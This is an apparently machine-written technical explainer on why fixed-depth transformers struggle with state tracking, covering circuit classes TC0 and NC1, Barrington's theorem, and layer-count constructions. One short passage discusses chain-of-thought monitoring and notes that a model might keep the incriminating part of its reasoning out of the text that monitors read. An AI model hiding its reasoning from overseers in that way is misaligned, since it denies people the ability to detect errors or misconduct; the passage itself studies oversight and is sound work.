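# State-tracking limits of fixed-depth transformers and what they mean for oversight

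## State tracking and how a transformer computes

State tracking means working out the current condition of something after a sequence of updates. A reader does it when following who holds which coin in a story, and a programmer does it when reading code that keeps changing its variables. Large language models, the AI systems that produce text and increasingly act as software agents, need it for the same jobs. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer sends its input through a fixed stack of layers, so the number of steps it can carry out one after another in a single pass hardly grows with the length of the input. State tracking exposes that limit because each update acts on the result of the one before.

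### Five cups

Five cups, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5, with a ball under cup A. A performer swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| After swapping 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| After swapping 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| After swapping 2 and 4 | C | D | E | B | A |

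The ball ends in position 5. If the performer had made the first two swaps in the opposite order, it would have ended in position 3. The final position therefore depends on the order of the swaps, and whether a given swap moves the ball depends on where the earlier ones left it.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) finds the same structure in less artificial settings: a Python list whose entries swap places, friends who trade coins, and a chess game recorded only as each move's starting and ending squares. Ordinary chess notation also names the piece, which may make the tracking easier. For software agents, the state can be the contents of a set of files. *LEAPS* (2026), a test of long-context tracking, gives a model files from a real code repository and the edits that programmers then made. The model must output three to five lines of the final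 code.

### The word problem

The general pattern fits in one line. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, write it as

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

where qₜ is the state after t updates, σₜ is the t-th update and δ is the rule that applies an update to a state. For the cups, q is an arrangement and σ is a swap.

It is often useful to study the updates separately from the states. A finite monoid is a finite set of updates with a rule that composes any two of them into a single update from the same set. The set must include an update that changes nothing, and the rule must be associative, meaning that (ab)c equals a(bc). The grouping of the updates therefore doesn't affect the result, though their order may. The monoid's word problem is to find the single update equal to a given sequence of updates. A method solves the word problem only if it is correct for sequences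 of every length.

Parity is the smallest interesting case. It has two updates: 0 leaves a light switch as it is, and 1 flips it. To compose updates, add them and keep only whether the sum is odd or even. Starting from "off", the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 turns the switch on, leaves it on, turns it off and turns it on again. The word 1011 has the same effect as the single update 1 because it contains an odd number of ones.

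Counting works the same way with ordinary addition, so +3, −1 and +2 combine to +4. The whole numbers form an infinite set, so a running count can outgrow any memory of fixed size. If the count wraps around like the hours on a clock, the set is finite, and parity is counting on a clock with two hours.

The cup example is the third case, permutation composition. Each swap can be written as a list of where it sends the cups in positions 1 to 5, so the three swaps are 32145, 12543 and 14325. To compose the first two, we follow each position through both swaps. A cup in position 1 goes to 3 and then to 5, a cup in position 2 stays, a cup in position 3 goes to 1 and stays there, and so on. The result is 52143. Composing that with the third swap gives 54123, which sends cup A to position 5, as in the table. If we compose the last two swaps first, we get 14523, and composing the first swap with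 that also gives 54123. The results match because composition is associative, and this property is the transformer's main way around its limit.

The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group called S5, which is the standard hard case of state tracking. The order of the updates matters in S5, unlike in parity and counting. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) explains that a 1986 result by the computer scientist David Barrington makes it possible to rewrite many other tracking tasks, such as simulating any machine with finitely many states, as the composition of permutations of five or more objects.

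Most everyday updates are simpler than swaps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates by what a line of code can do to a variable: set it permanently, overwrite it, change it using its own current value (add 5 to x), or change it using another variable, as in a swap. Overwriting is easy to follow because only the last write counts. Parity and counting are updates of the third kind. In a swap, each variable's new value depends on the other's current value, and the line of code gives neither value.

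### Inside one forward pass

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Each layer then computes a new vector for every token in two stages, which *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) defines formally.

The first stage is attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The layer computes a query qᵢ from the vector at position i, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from the vector at each position j. The score qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of entries in each key, measures how well position j matches the query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. In a language model that generates text, a mask sets the weight of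 every later position to zero, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. The second stage is a small feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. Each stage adds its output to the vector it started from.

The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the vector that the last layer produces at the last token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one output token.

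A transformer's computation can be drawn as a grid, with tokens from left to right and layers from bottom to top. The vector at token t in layer l depends only on the vectors in layer l − 1 at token t and the tokens to its left. Information therefore moves up, or up and to the right, but never sideways within a layer. The depth is fixed because a longer input makes the grid wider but not taller. With 40 layers, the longest chain in which each result feeds the next has 40 layer-steps, whether the input has ten tokens or a hundred thousand.

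The obvious way for a transformer to track the cups is to handle one swap per layer, so that layer 1 works out the arrangement after the first swap, layer 2 the arrangement after the second, and so on. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains that each new state must then be computed in a higher layer than the last, until no layers remain. With this method, a 40-layer model runs out of layers at the 41st swap.

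A better method uses associativity. One layer composes neighbouring swaps in pairs, and the next composes the results in pairs, so three layers combine eight swaps into a single permutation. Ten layers could in principle handle 1,024 swaps. But the number of layers needed still grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, and the model's designer fixes the number of layers before training.

Because information moves only upward through the layers, a conclusion that forms in a high layer is unavailable to the lower layers at every later token. This second effect of the one-way flow appears well before the model runs out of layers. Mozer and colleagues illustrate it with a story about a man who takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun had earlier found that in Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, the vector for such an ambiguous word mixes both meanings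 in the shallow layers and settles on the right one only in deeper layers. When a later question asks about a cash machine at this bank, the shallow layers start again from the mixed meaning, and the model can answer as if the man had gone to a financial institution.

### Updating a stored state

Recurrent neural networks, the older design for handling sequences, do not have this problem. A recurrent network keeps one vector of fixed size as its memory and updates it at each token:

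hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

Here uₜ is the new token's vector and g is the same learned function at every step. This has nearly the same form as the state-update rule above. In the grid, information can now move right without moving up a layer, so the number of sequential steps grows with the number of tokens. When Merrill and colleagues trained networks to compose permutations, simple recurrent networks learned the task with a single layer, while transformers with a fixed number of layers did not.

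A recurrent network of this kind is slower to train than a transformer because it has to finish one token before it starts the next, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. Developers have tried to combine state tracking with fast training in "linear" recurrent networks, whose simpler updates can run in parallel. But Merrill and colleagues proved that two well-known designs of this type, S4 and Mamba, face much the same limits on state tracking as transformers do.

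### Writing the state down

A transformer can also get more steps by writing. After each forward pass, the system appends the new token to the input, and the next pass takes that token in at the first layer, carrying a result from the last layer back to the first. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer and can read back as it continues. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a standard transformer, the chain of thought is the only route from later layers to earlier ones.

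For the cups, a model can write "CBADE" after the first swap, then "CBEDA", then "CDEBA". To write each line, it reads the previous line and applies one swap, so the work per line stays the same however long the sequence gets. The number of sequential steps now grows with the amount of text the model writes. Of everything the upper layers compute in a pass, only the chosen token returns to the lower layers. Some newer designs return internal vectors instead of text, which carry more information, and others add steps within a pass by running the same layers several times (looped transformers).

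Mozer and colleagues call chain of thought "a cop out" for inferences that people make without noticing. For example, a reader can remember which kind of bank a story is about without writing it down. The researchers would prefer a return to recurrence, so that a model could carry such information forward in its activations.

### Looking back instead

Transformers do well despite their fixed depth in large part because they keep the whole input available. A recurrent network has to store an early fact and carry it through everything that follows, because it cannot go back to the original text. A transformer can use attention to retrieve the fact when it is needed. This turns many tracking problems into retrieval problems, which take few steps to solve.

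*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a tradeoff between tracking state and recalling information in small networks trained on short pieces of code. In one task, the code repeatedly swapped the values of five variables, and the network had to give the final value of one of them. A transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, while a linear recurrent network stayed close to perfect at every length tested. In the other task, the code listed many bits, and the network had to give the bit at a stated position. The transformer was close to perfect, but the recurrent network's accuracy dropped to 83% with 64 bits and 68% with 128, because a fixed-size memory can hold only a limited amount of information. The recurrent network's success on swaps depended on a design detail that lets an update alternate between two states. Without it, the network's accuracy after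 128 swaps was 22%.

Language models trained on ordinary text also seem to look back for the information they need instead of tracking state as they read. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models short stories that place objects in seven boxes (the peach is in Box 1), add or move objects (put the watch into Box 1, move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1), and end with "Box 1 contains the". They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a given fact from a model's internal vectors. In CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, probes at the last token could tell whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, against about 50% for guessing. Accuracy stayed below 30%, against about 12% for guessing, when probes had to locate every object mentioned, regardless of which box the question was about. The model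 apparently kept no running map of the boxes and instead collected what it needed about Box 1 once the question came. The probes were linear, so they could have missed a map stored in a more complicated form, but probes at the earlier sentences found no running record either.

Tang and colleagues found that the models handle "remove the hat from Box 0" by marking the hat as gone, largely ignoring which box is named. This shortcut gives the right answer in most stories. But when the hat was in Box 3, so that the instruction should have changed nothing, CodeLlama-13B wrongly removed it from Box 3 in 84% of cases and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. When a story removed an object and later put it in another box, the smaller model omitted it 62% of the time and the larger one only 1%. Scale therefore nearly eliminated the second error but only reduced the first. Both models are old, and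 both answered without a chain of thought.

The shortcut works because the sentences name the objects. To find the watch, a model can look for the sentences that mention the watch. In the cup game, no sentence after the first mentions the ball, and the effect of "swap positions 3 and 5" on the ball depends on where the earlier swaps left it. Ordinary prose is much more like the boxes than the cups. It repeats names and restates facts, and it seldom contains long runs of changes that refer only to one another. A transformer can therefore appear to keep track of a situation over many pages without updating anything, and ordinary use rarely reveals the limit.

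### Circuit depth

Layers are a rough unit for measuring such a limit, since one layer in one design may do as much as three in another. Circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, is better. A circuit breaks a computation into gates, each of which performs a simple operation, joined by wires that never form a loop. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) applies this measure to neural networks, using gates that take at most two numbers. The circuit depth of a function is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes it, excluding extremely large circuits because a giant lookup table can compute anything. With one processor for every gate, depth is the time the computation takes, because it counts the steps that must wait for one another,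 regardless of how many others run in parallel.

A circuit that computes the parity of eight bits by adding one bit at a time has depth seven. A tree that combines the bits in pairs has depth three. No circuit of two-input gates can do better, so the function's circuit depth is three, and the chain is deeper than the problem requires.

By the same measure, the depth of a forward pass grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. Attention adds up values from all the tokens, and a tree of two-input gates that adds T numbers has depth log₂ T. Doubling the input length therefore adds a fixed number of levels to a forward pass, whereas it doubles the length of a recurrent network's update chain. Proofs about transformers compare this growth with the depth a problem requires, using two classes of circuits called TC0 and NC1.

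The limit could make AI systems easier to oversee. Korbak and colleagues argue that a transformer must route any sufficiently long chain of reasoning through text, which humans can understand by default, though they add that a model might still keep the incriminating part out of that text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this reliance on text as a reason to avoid the recurrent designs that Mozer and colleagues recommend. This raises the questions of which failures the limit predicts in AI agents and in their monitors (the models or people that read an agent's actions or reasoning to detect errors or misconduct), and how much of an agent's reasoning it forces into steps that people can read.

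## Proofs of what one forward pass cannot compute

A forward pass and the cup game have about the same depth when measured in two-input gates, because a tree of log₂ n levels can compute attention's sums or compose n swaps. To distinguish them, complexity theorists use gates that take any number of inputs. With the right gates of this kind, adding n numbers takes a fixed number of levels, however large n gets. The number of levels needed to compose n permutations of five objects probably grows with n, and the main proof about state tracking in transformers depends on this difference.

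### Three classes of circuits

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. In the classes AC0, TC0 and NC1, the number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n. The classes differ in which gates they allow and how deep the circuits may be.

AC0 circuits have constant depth and use NOT gates along with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs. They can find the value last written to a variable. Suppose each line of a program sets x to 0, sets x to 1, or doesn't set x. For each line, one AND gate checks that the line sets x to 1 and that no later line sets x. An OR gate checks whether any line passed. A longer program needs more gates but no more depth.

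TC0 circuits also have constant depth, but they add threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k, or at most k, of their inputs are 1. A majority gate is one example. TC0 circuits can compute parity. For a five-bit string, a circuit can check whether the number of ones is exactly 1, 3 or 5. The check for 3 combines an "at least 3" gate with an "at most 3" gate, and an OR gate combines the results of all the checks. AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, as Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved in the early 1980s.

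NC1 circuits use only two-input gates, but their depth may grow in proportion to log n. The S5 word problem is in NC1, because a small fixed circuit can compose any two permutations, and a tree of these circuits can compose the whole sequence. NC1 also contains everything in TC0, since a tree of two-input gates can count ones in logarithmic depth. Whether NC1 contains anything outside TC0 is a long-standing question.

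### A forward pass as a threshold circuit

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and "log precision". Log precision means that every value in the transformer, including intermediate results, has at most c log₂ n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. GPT-3 took up to 2,048 tokens, for which log₂ n is 11, and the numbers inside such models have 16 or 32 bits. At log precision, a vector can encode a position in the text, so one token can point to another, but it cannot hold the whole input. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any computer program relied on numbers of unlimited precision.

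The proof turns the transformer into a circuit piece by piece. Most of the pieces, such as the score between two tokens or the feed-forward network at one position, work on a few values at a time. Their inputs total c log₂ n bits for some constant c, so there are only n^c possible inputs, and the circuit can store every answer in a table. One AND gate recognises each possible input. For each output bit, an OR gate collects the inputs for which that bit should be 1. Including the NOT gates, the table has depth 3. With 1,024 tokens and 20 bits of input, it needs about a million AND gates, which is inefficient but still polynomial in n. The table works for any function of so few bits, so the result holds however complex the feed-forward network's function is.

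Attention's sums are the exception, because they take in values from all n tokens, and a table for that many bits would be exponentially large. Here the proof needs threshold gates. Mathematicians already knew that threshold circuits of constant depth can add n integers of n bits each. Merrill and Sabharwal convert each floating-point number into a long integer, add the integers exactly and round the sum back to c log₂ n bits. If the adding circuit has depth a, one layer of the transformer costs:

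| Step | Circuit depth |
|---|---|
| Compute the scores for all pairs of tokens | 3 |
| Add up the scores for each token | a |
| Divide each score by that sum and multiply by the value | 3 |
| Add up the weighted values | a |
| Combine the attention heads and apply the feed-forward network | 3 |

An attention head is one of several copies of the attention operation that run side by side in a layer. Turning the tokens into vectors adds 3 levels at the start, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)L. For 40 layers, the depth is 363 + 80a. This depth does not depend on n, so the transformer is in TC0.

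So far, the circuits for different input lengths could be unrelated. Such "non-uniform" families can solve problems that no computer program can, because the circuit for each length can have its own answer built in. In a uniform family, a single program must be able to print the circuit for any length n using memory proportional to log n. Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers meet this stricter standard. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so the program needs to track little more than the layer, the position and the length. The proof assumes that the program can compute the entries of the lookup tables within the same memory limit, which it can for ordinary feed-forward networks.

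Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that the limit comes from parallelism itself, so any design that can process all tokens at once, as transformers do in training, may have similar limits. They add that the restriction could conceivably help a model learn by narrowing what it can represent.

### Five cups and Barrington's theorem

Barrington's theorem of 1986 connects TC0 to the cups. It states that the S5 word problem is NC1-complete, which means that the problem is in NC1 and that a very simple circuit can rewrite any NC1 problem as a sequence of permutations of five objects whose composition gives the answer.

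The rewriting represents "false" by a sequence of permutations that leaves every cup where it was, and "true" by one that moves all five cups around in a single loop. An input bit needs just one permutation. The sequence for "X and Y" is the sequence for X, then the sequence for Y, then the reverse of X, then the reverse of Y. If X is false, its two parts do nothing and Y is simply undone, so no cup moves. The same happens if Y is false. If both are true, the cups move, because the order of permutations matters and the last two steps don't cancel the first two. For example, if X amounts to 23451 and Y to 31524, the four steps give 35214, which sends a cup from position 1 to 3, 2, 5, 4 and back to 1. This is also a single loop of five, so it can serve as "true" in the next gate up.

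A NOT gate needs only one extra permutation, and OR gates can be built from AND and NOT. Each level of AND or OR gates makes the sequence about four times as long. A circuit with c log₂ n levels therefore becomes a sequence whose length is polynomial in n.

If TC0 circuits could solve the S5 word problem, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the S5 word problem in one forward pass, although one whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length could.

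The trick fails with four cups. Of the 24 permutations of four cups, steps of the form "X, Y, undo X, undo Y" generate only the 12 made of an even number of swaps. Applying the same steps to these 12 generates just four permutations: the identity, which changes nothing, and the three that swap two separate pairs. Order doesn't matter among those four, so a third round leaves only the identity. An AND nested three deep would therefore come out as "false" whatever its inputs were. A group is called solvable if repeating this process eventually leaves only the identity. With five cups, the process reduces the 120 permutations to 60 but no further, so S5, the group of all 120, is not solvable.

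The shrinking also provides a method for tracking four cups. Going from 24 to 12 divides by two, going from 12 to 4 divides by three, and going from 4 to 1 divides by two twice. The arrangement of the cups can therefore be tracked with four small counters, one that cycles through three values and three that cycle through two, where each counter's changes depend on the values of the counters before it. Threshold circuits can count, so they can run each counter at constant depth. Parity is even easier because it needs only one two-value counter. It is in TC0, so a proof that transformers are confined to TC0 does not rule out that they can compute it.

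### Whether TC0 and NC1 differ

Most complexity theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, and the known bounds come close to proving it. Threshold circuits of depth d need at least n^(1 + 1/c^d) wires to solve certain NC1-complete problems, with c about 2.41. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that proving the same bound for every c above 1 would prove that the two classes differ.

AI systems have answered many old questions in complexity theory since October 2026, but no announced result is known to settle whether TC0 equals NC1. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of proofs that OpenAI had released by October 7, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles refers to separating TC0 from NC1. In late November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, the analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026),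 Lance Fortnow considers the proof a major step but sees no technique in it for separating traditional complexity classes. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson is more optimistic and now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long.

According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI proved in October that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. Many hardness results depended on this hypothesis, which assumed a limit on how fast any algorithm could solve a basic logic problem. The assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ could also turn out to be false, which is a reason to keep stating it. If they were equal, constant-depth circuits for the cup game would exist, though they might be far larger or deeper than any real model. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, from November 2026, still states the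 assumption explicitly.

### Four levels of state tracking

That paper's four kinds of update form a hierarchy. Each level contains the ones below it, and S5 is at the top. The circuit classes in the table apply to tracking problems with finitely many states.

| Level | Line of code | Technical name | Circuit class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | `let x = 4` | r-trivial | within AC0 |
| Overwrite | `x = 4` | aperiodic | AC0 |
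| Increment | `x = x + 5` | soluble | TC0, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Swap | `x, y = y, x` | general finite | NC1 |

The increments wrap around, and "soluble" is another word for solvable.

A set of updates is aperiodic if, for every update x, there is a number k such that k repetitions of x have the same effect as k + 1. Setting a variable to 4 meets this condition with k = 1, because setting it again changes nothing. No k works for flipping a switch, because every flip changes its position, so parity belongs one level up. At the write-once level, once the combined effect of a sequence of updates changes, further updates can never restore it.

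The hierarchy rests on a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965. Any finite set of updates can be broken down into a cascade of basic parts, each of which reads the input and the current states of the earlier parts. The write-once level needs only a flag that can be set but not cleared. Overwriting needs a memory cell that holds the last value written. The increment level adds counters that wrap around after a prime number of steps, and the top level adds groups such as the 60 even permutations of five objects, which cannot be broken down into smaller groups.

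What a transformer can compute in one forward pass depends largely on how many bits it uses for each number. In the table, "softmax" means ordinary attention. Averaging hard attention is an idealised version in which each token attends equally to all the positions that tie for the highest score and ignores the rest.

| Transformer | Bits per number | What it can track at every length |
|---|---|---|
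| Softmax, fixed precision | The same for every input length | Exactly the write-once level |
| Softmax, mixed precision | Fixed, except inside attention's sums | More than write-once, but not all of overwriting |
| Softmax, log precision | Grows with log n | At most the increment level, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Averaging hard attention, log precision | Grows with log n | Exactly the increment level, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

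It is unknown whether softmax attention with log precision can handle everything at the increment level. The fixed-precision result depends on how the model rounds. If it adds numbers strictly from left to right, it can also handle some overwriting, but nothing beyond that level.

The constructions behind the last row show why the number of bits matters. To find the latest write, an attention head needs keys with a term that increases with position, so that the rightmost write gets the highest score. With a fixed number of bits, a model cannot number the positions of an arbitrarily long input. To run a clock with p hours, heads that average over all earlier tokens count how often each possible increment has occurred, seven layers reduce those counts to remainders after division by p, and a final step combines the remainders. The constructions use eight layers for each clock and one for each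 memory cell, so the four clocks for four cups take 32 layers regardless of the number of swaps.

Neither idealisation fits real models exactly. Real models have fixed precision, as in the first row, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that it can be large compared with what short inputs require. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, enough to number every token in a fairly long document. The choice of idealisation changes the result for parity, which a log-precision transformer with averaging hard attention can compute at every length but a fixed-precision softmax transformer cannot.

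If TC0 and NC1 differ, none of the four variants can track five cups, but at least one design that trains in parallel can. Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network, reaches the top level with fixed precision if its updates can reverse the sign of a stored value. This weakens the conjecture that parallel training necessarily limits a model to TC0.

### Bounds that need no conjecture

No softmax transformer with fixed or mixed precision can compute parity or track five cups correctly at every input length. The proofs hold whether or not TC0 equals NC1.

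In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020), Michael Hahn had proved a bound of this sort for transformers with hard attention, where each head takes its value from the single best-matching position. Hahn showed that an adversary can fix a small fraction of the input bits so that the heads attend to them. The output then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits, however long the input. Flipping any other free bit changes the parity of the string but not the output, so the transformer must get one of the two strings wrong. Merrill and Sabharwal cite this work, along with a later paper by Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank, as showing that such transformers can compute only functions in AC0, which excludes even majority vote. Hard attention is a strong assumption, because ordinary attention can average over many tokens, which makes majority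 votes easy.

Other unconditional proofs work by counting how much information can pass through a layer. Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou studied function composition in their 2024 paper *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*. A prompt might list the fathers of n people, then the birthplaces of n people, and then ask where Ann's father was born. The model has to find Ann's father in the first list, then look up his birthplace in the second.

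With a single layer, the last token has to collect information about birthplaces before it has received the identity of Ann's father. Suppose the layer has H attention heads, each of which returns d numbers of p bits. From the list of birthplaces, the last token receives only a weighted sum and a total weight for each head, or H(d + 1)p bits. With n people and n possible birthplaces, there are n^n possible lists, which take n log₂ n bits to distinguish. If H(d + 1)p is smaller than n log₂ n, two different lists must produce the same bits. Those lists differ in at least one person's birthplace. If that person is Ann's father, the layer gives the same answer for both lists, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

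A layer with 32 heads that each return 128 numbers of 16 bits can pass on 66,048 bits, so the bound takes effect at about 5,300 people. Peng and colleagues also proved a minimum failure rate for the layer on random lists and questions, which is roughly one question in six with 10,000 people.

A second layer removes the obstacle, since the first can fetch the father's name and the second his birthplace. Later in 2024, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu extended the method to deeper models in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer*. They proved that for any fixed L, a transformer with L layers and the usual mask on later tokens needs a width that grows as a power of the input length to carry out a certain L-step composition, while L + 1 layers can do it with exponentially less. This was the first unconditional bound for ordinary attention with several layers. But the exponent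 shrinks quickly as L grows, so for dozens of layers the bound requires only a tiny width at any realistic input length.

### Long inputs and worst cases

A proof that a model cannot solve a problem shows only that it must make some mistakes, and often these could be confined to a few odd inputs. The S5 word problem is unusual because any sequence of permutations can be disguised as a random one. To do this, one inserts a random permutation and its inverse between each pair of neighbours, adds a random permutation at either end, and merges the inserted pieces with the originals. The new sequence is completely random, but the original result can be recovered from its result. A shallow circuit that was right on 60% of random sequences could therefore solve any sequence by disguising it many times and taking a majority vote. So if even non-uniform TC0 circuits cannot solve everything in NC1,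 the limit applies to typical sequences as well as the worst ones. The proofs give no error rate for real documents and programs, which are not random sequences of permutations.

The proofs also cover only one forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their formal setup excludes transformers that read their own earlier output, so the bound does not apply to a model that writes down intermediate states.

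Input length is the largest gap between the theorems and practice. The TC0 result gives no length at which a particular model starts to fail, and Merrill and Sabharwal caution that transformers may solve such problems easily when inputs are short. By composing swaps in pairs, 40 layers could in principle handle 2^40 swaps, about a trillion, far more than fit in a model's input. So when a 40-layer model loses track after fifty swaps, lack of depth is not enough to explain the failure. Training may not have found the pairwise method.

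## Proofs of what one forward pass can still compute, and what is hard to learn

The length of sequence a real transformer can track with the pairwise method depends on how many layers each round of pairing needs. Separate theory addresses whether training finds such a method.

### Eight swaps in three rounds

Suppose the performer in the cup game makes eight swaps: positions 1 and 3, 3 and 5, 2 and 4, 1 and 2, 4 and 5, 2 and 3, 1 and 5, and finally 1 and 4. As before, each list of digits gives the new positions of the cups in positions 1 to 5.

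| Stage | Permutations |
|---|---|
| Start | 32145, 12543, 14325, 21345, 12354, 13245, 52341, 42315 |
| After round 1 | 52143, 24315, 13254, 52314 |
| After round 2 | 54213, 53241 |
| After round 3 | 14352 |

The final list sends the cup in position 1 back to position 1, so the ball ends where it started. Following the ball one swap at a time gives the same answer, since it moves from 1 to 3, to 5, to 4 and back to 1.

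Each extra round doubles the number of updates the method can handle. Sixteen rounds cover 65,536 updates, which is enough for a sequence of 64,000, and seventeen are enough for a sequence of 128,000.

A language model may need the state after every update, not just the last. A variant called an associative scan computes all of these states in the same number of rounds. In round 1, each token composes its own update with the one just before it. In round 2, it composes its result with the one two places back, and in round 3 with the one four places back. After three rounds, the seventh token holds the composition of the first seven swaps, and the eighth token holds that of all eight. This takes more parallel work, because each token keeps composing until its result covers every update so far.

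### How many layers a round takes

Liu and colleagues call a solution a "shortcut" if its depth grows more slowly than the sequence length, and they proved that every finite-state machine has one. For a machine with |Q| states and a sequence of T updates, a transformer with log₂ T layers (rounded up) can give the correct state after every update. It needs two attention heads per layer and vectors of 2|Q| + 2 numbers. Following the ball among five positions therefore requires vectors of 12 numbers, and 16 layers are enough for 64,000 swaps. In each layer, one head fetches the result from the right distance back, the other keeps the token's own result, and the feed-forward network composes the two.

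If the machine is solvable, the number of layers need not depend on T at all, as with four cups, although the feed-forward networks in Liu and colleagues' construction get wider as T grows. For example, suppose a robot moves left or right along a corridor and stays put when it hits a wall. Two layers can track it however long the corridor is, if the model also has an operation for taking the maximum of several numbers. The model finds the last time the robot was at a wall and adds up the moves since then.

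The logarithmic construction's weights depend on T, so a longer sequence needs a different model, and the construction leaves out the step in which each stage adds its output to its input vector. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) removed both limitations in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise, such as the set of all swap sequences that return the ball to position 1. They proved that, for any regular language, a single block of 8 layers, repeated log₂ n times (rounded up) and followed by 9 final layers, recognises strings of every length n with the same weights. If each layer may have its own weights, chosen for a maximum length, 4 layers per round and 5 extra layers are enough.

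A round takes several layers because half the tokens drop out each time. For each remaining token, the model has to find the nearest remaining token to its left, fetch that token's permutation, compose the two permutations and erase the old value so that it doesn't mix with the new one. Meanwhile, the model works out which tokens stay in play by counting them from the left and checking whether each count is even. That check takes up to eight layers when every round must use the same weights, but only one when the weights can differ between rounds.

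| Updates | Rounds | Layers, Liu and colleagues | Layers, Merrill and Sabharwal, separate weights | Layers, Merrill and Sabharwal, repeated block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 17 | 33 |
| 256 | 8 | 8 | 37 | 73 |
| 64,000 | 16 | 16 | 69 | 137 |

By the more realistic count, a 40-layer model with separate weights can track 256 swaps, not the trillion that one layer per round would allow. An 80-layer model can track 262,144. A known construction reaches these lengths, and a better one might go further. Some tasks also have proven lower bounds on the number of layers. Mozer and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Fagnou and colleagues that one entity-tracking task with n changes of state requires at least log n + 1 layers.

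Making a transformer wider is a poor substitute for adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC0, even if its width grows as a power of the input length.

The same doubling can determine whether a network of n points contains a path from one given point to another, a problem that underlies much multi-step reasoning. In each round, the model marks a path from i to j if it has already found one from i to some k and one from k to j. This doubles the length of path it can detect. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 2 layers per round and 18 extra, so 32 layers can handle 128 points. It also needs n³ filler tokens, or about 2.1 million for 128 points. Filler tokens have no content but give a model more parallel computation before it answers.

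### Counting with averages

Counting does not need sequential rounds, because attention can combine contributions from all tokens at once. But attention returns an average. If a head gives every token equal weight, and the tokens of interest have the value 1 and the others 0, its output is the proportion c/n, where c is the count and n is the number of tokens. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, illustrate the problem by repeating a sequence. This doubles every count but leaves every proportion the same, so an attention layer without positional information cannot distinguish the repeated sequence from the original.

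A model can recover the count c if it also has the input length n. In Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions, a second head gives the value 1 to the first token only, so its average is 1/n. The vectors (c/n, 1/n) and (c, 1) point in the same direction, so layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size, makes them equal.

Numerical precision limits the input length for which this works. With n tokens, neighbouring counts give proportions only 1/n apart, so a single number needs about log₂ n bits to keep them distinct, or 10 bits for 1,000 tokens and 16 for 64,000. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has only eight significant bits, so it rounds 600/1,000 and 601/1,000 to the same value. A model could spread the count over several entries of a vector, but it would have to learn to do so in training.

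Vocabulary size matters too. Suppose the task is to count how many times the last token occurs in the input. If the model's vectors have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, each token can have its own entry. For the input "a b c a", uniform attention then returns the frequencies (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and the feed-forward network picks out the entry for "a". Yehudai and colleagues proved that one layer with one head is enough for this histogram method at any input length.

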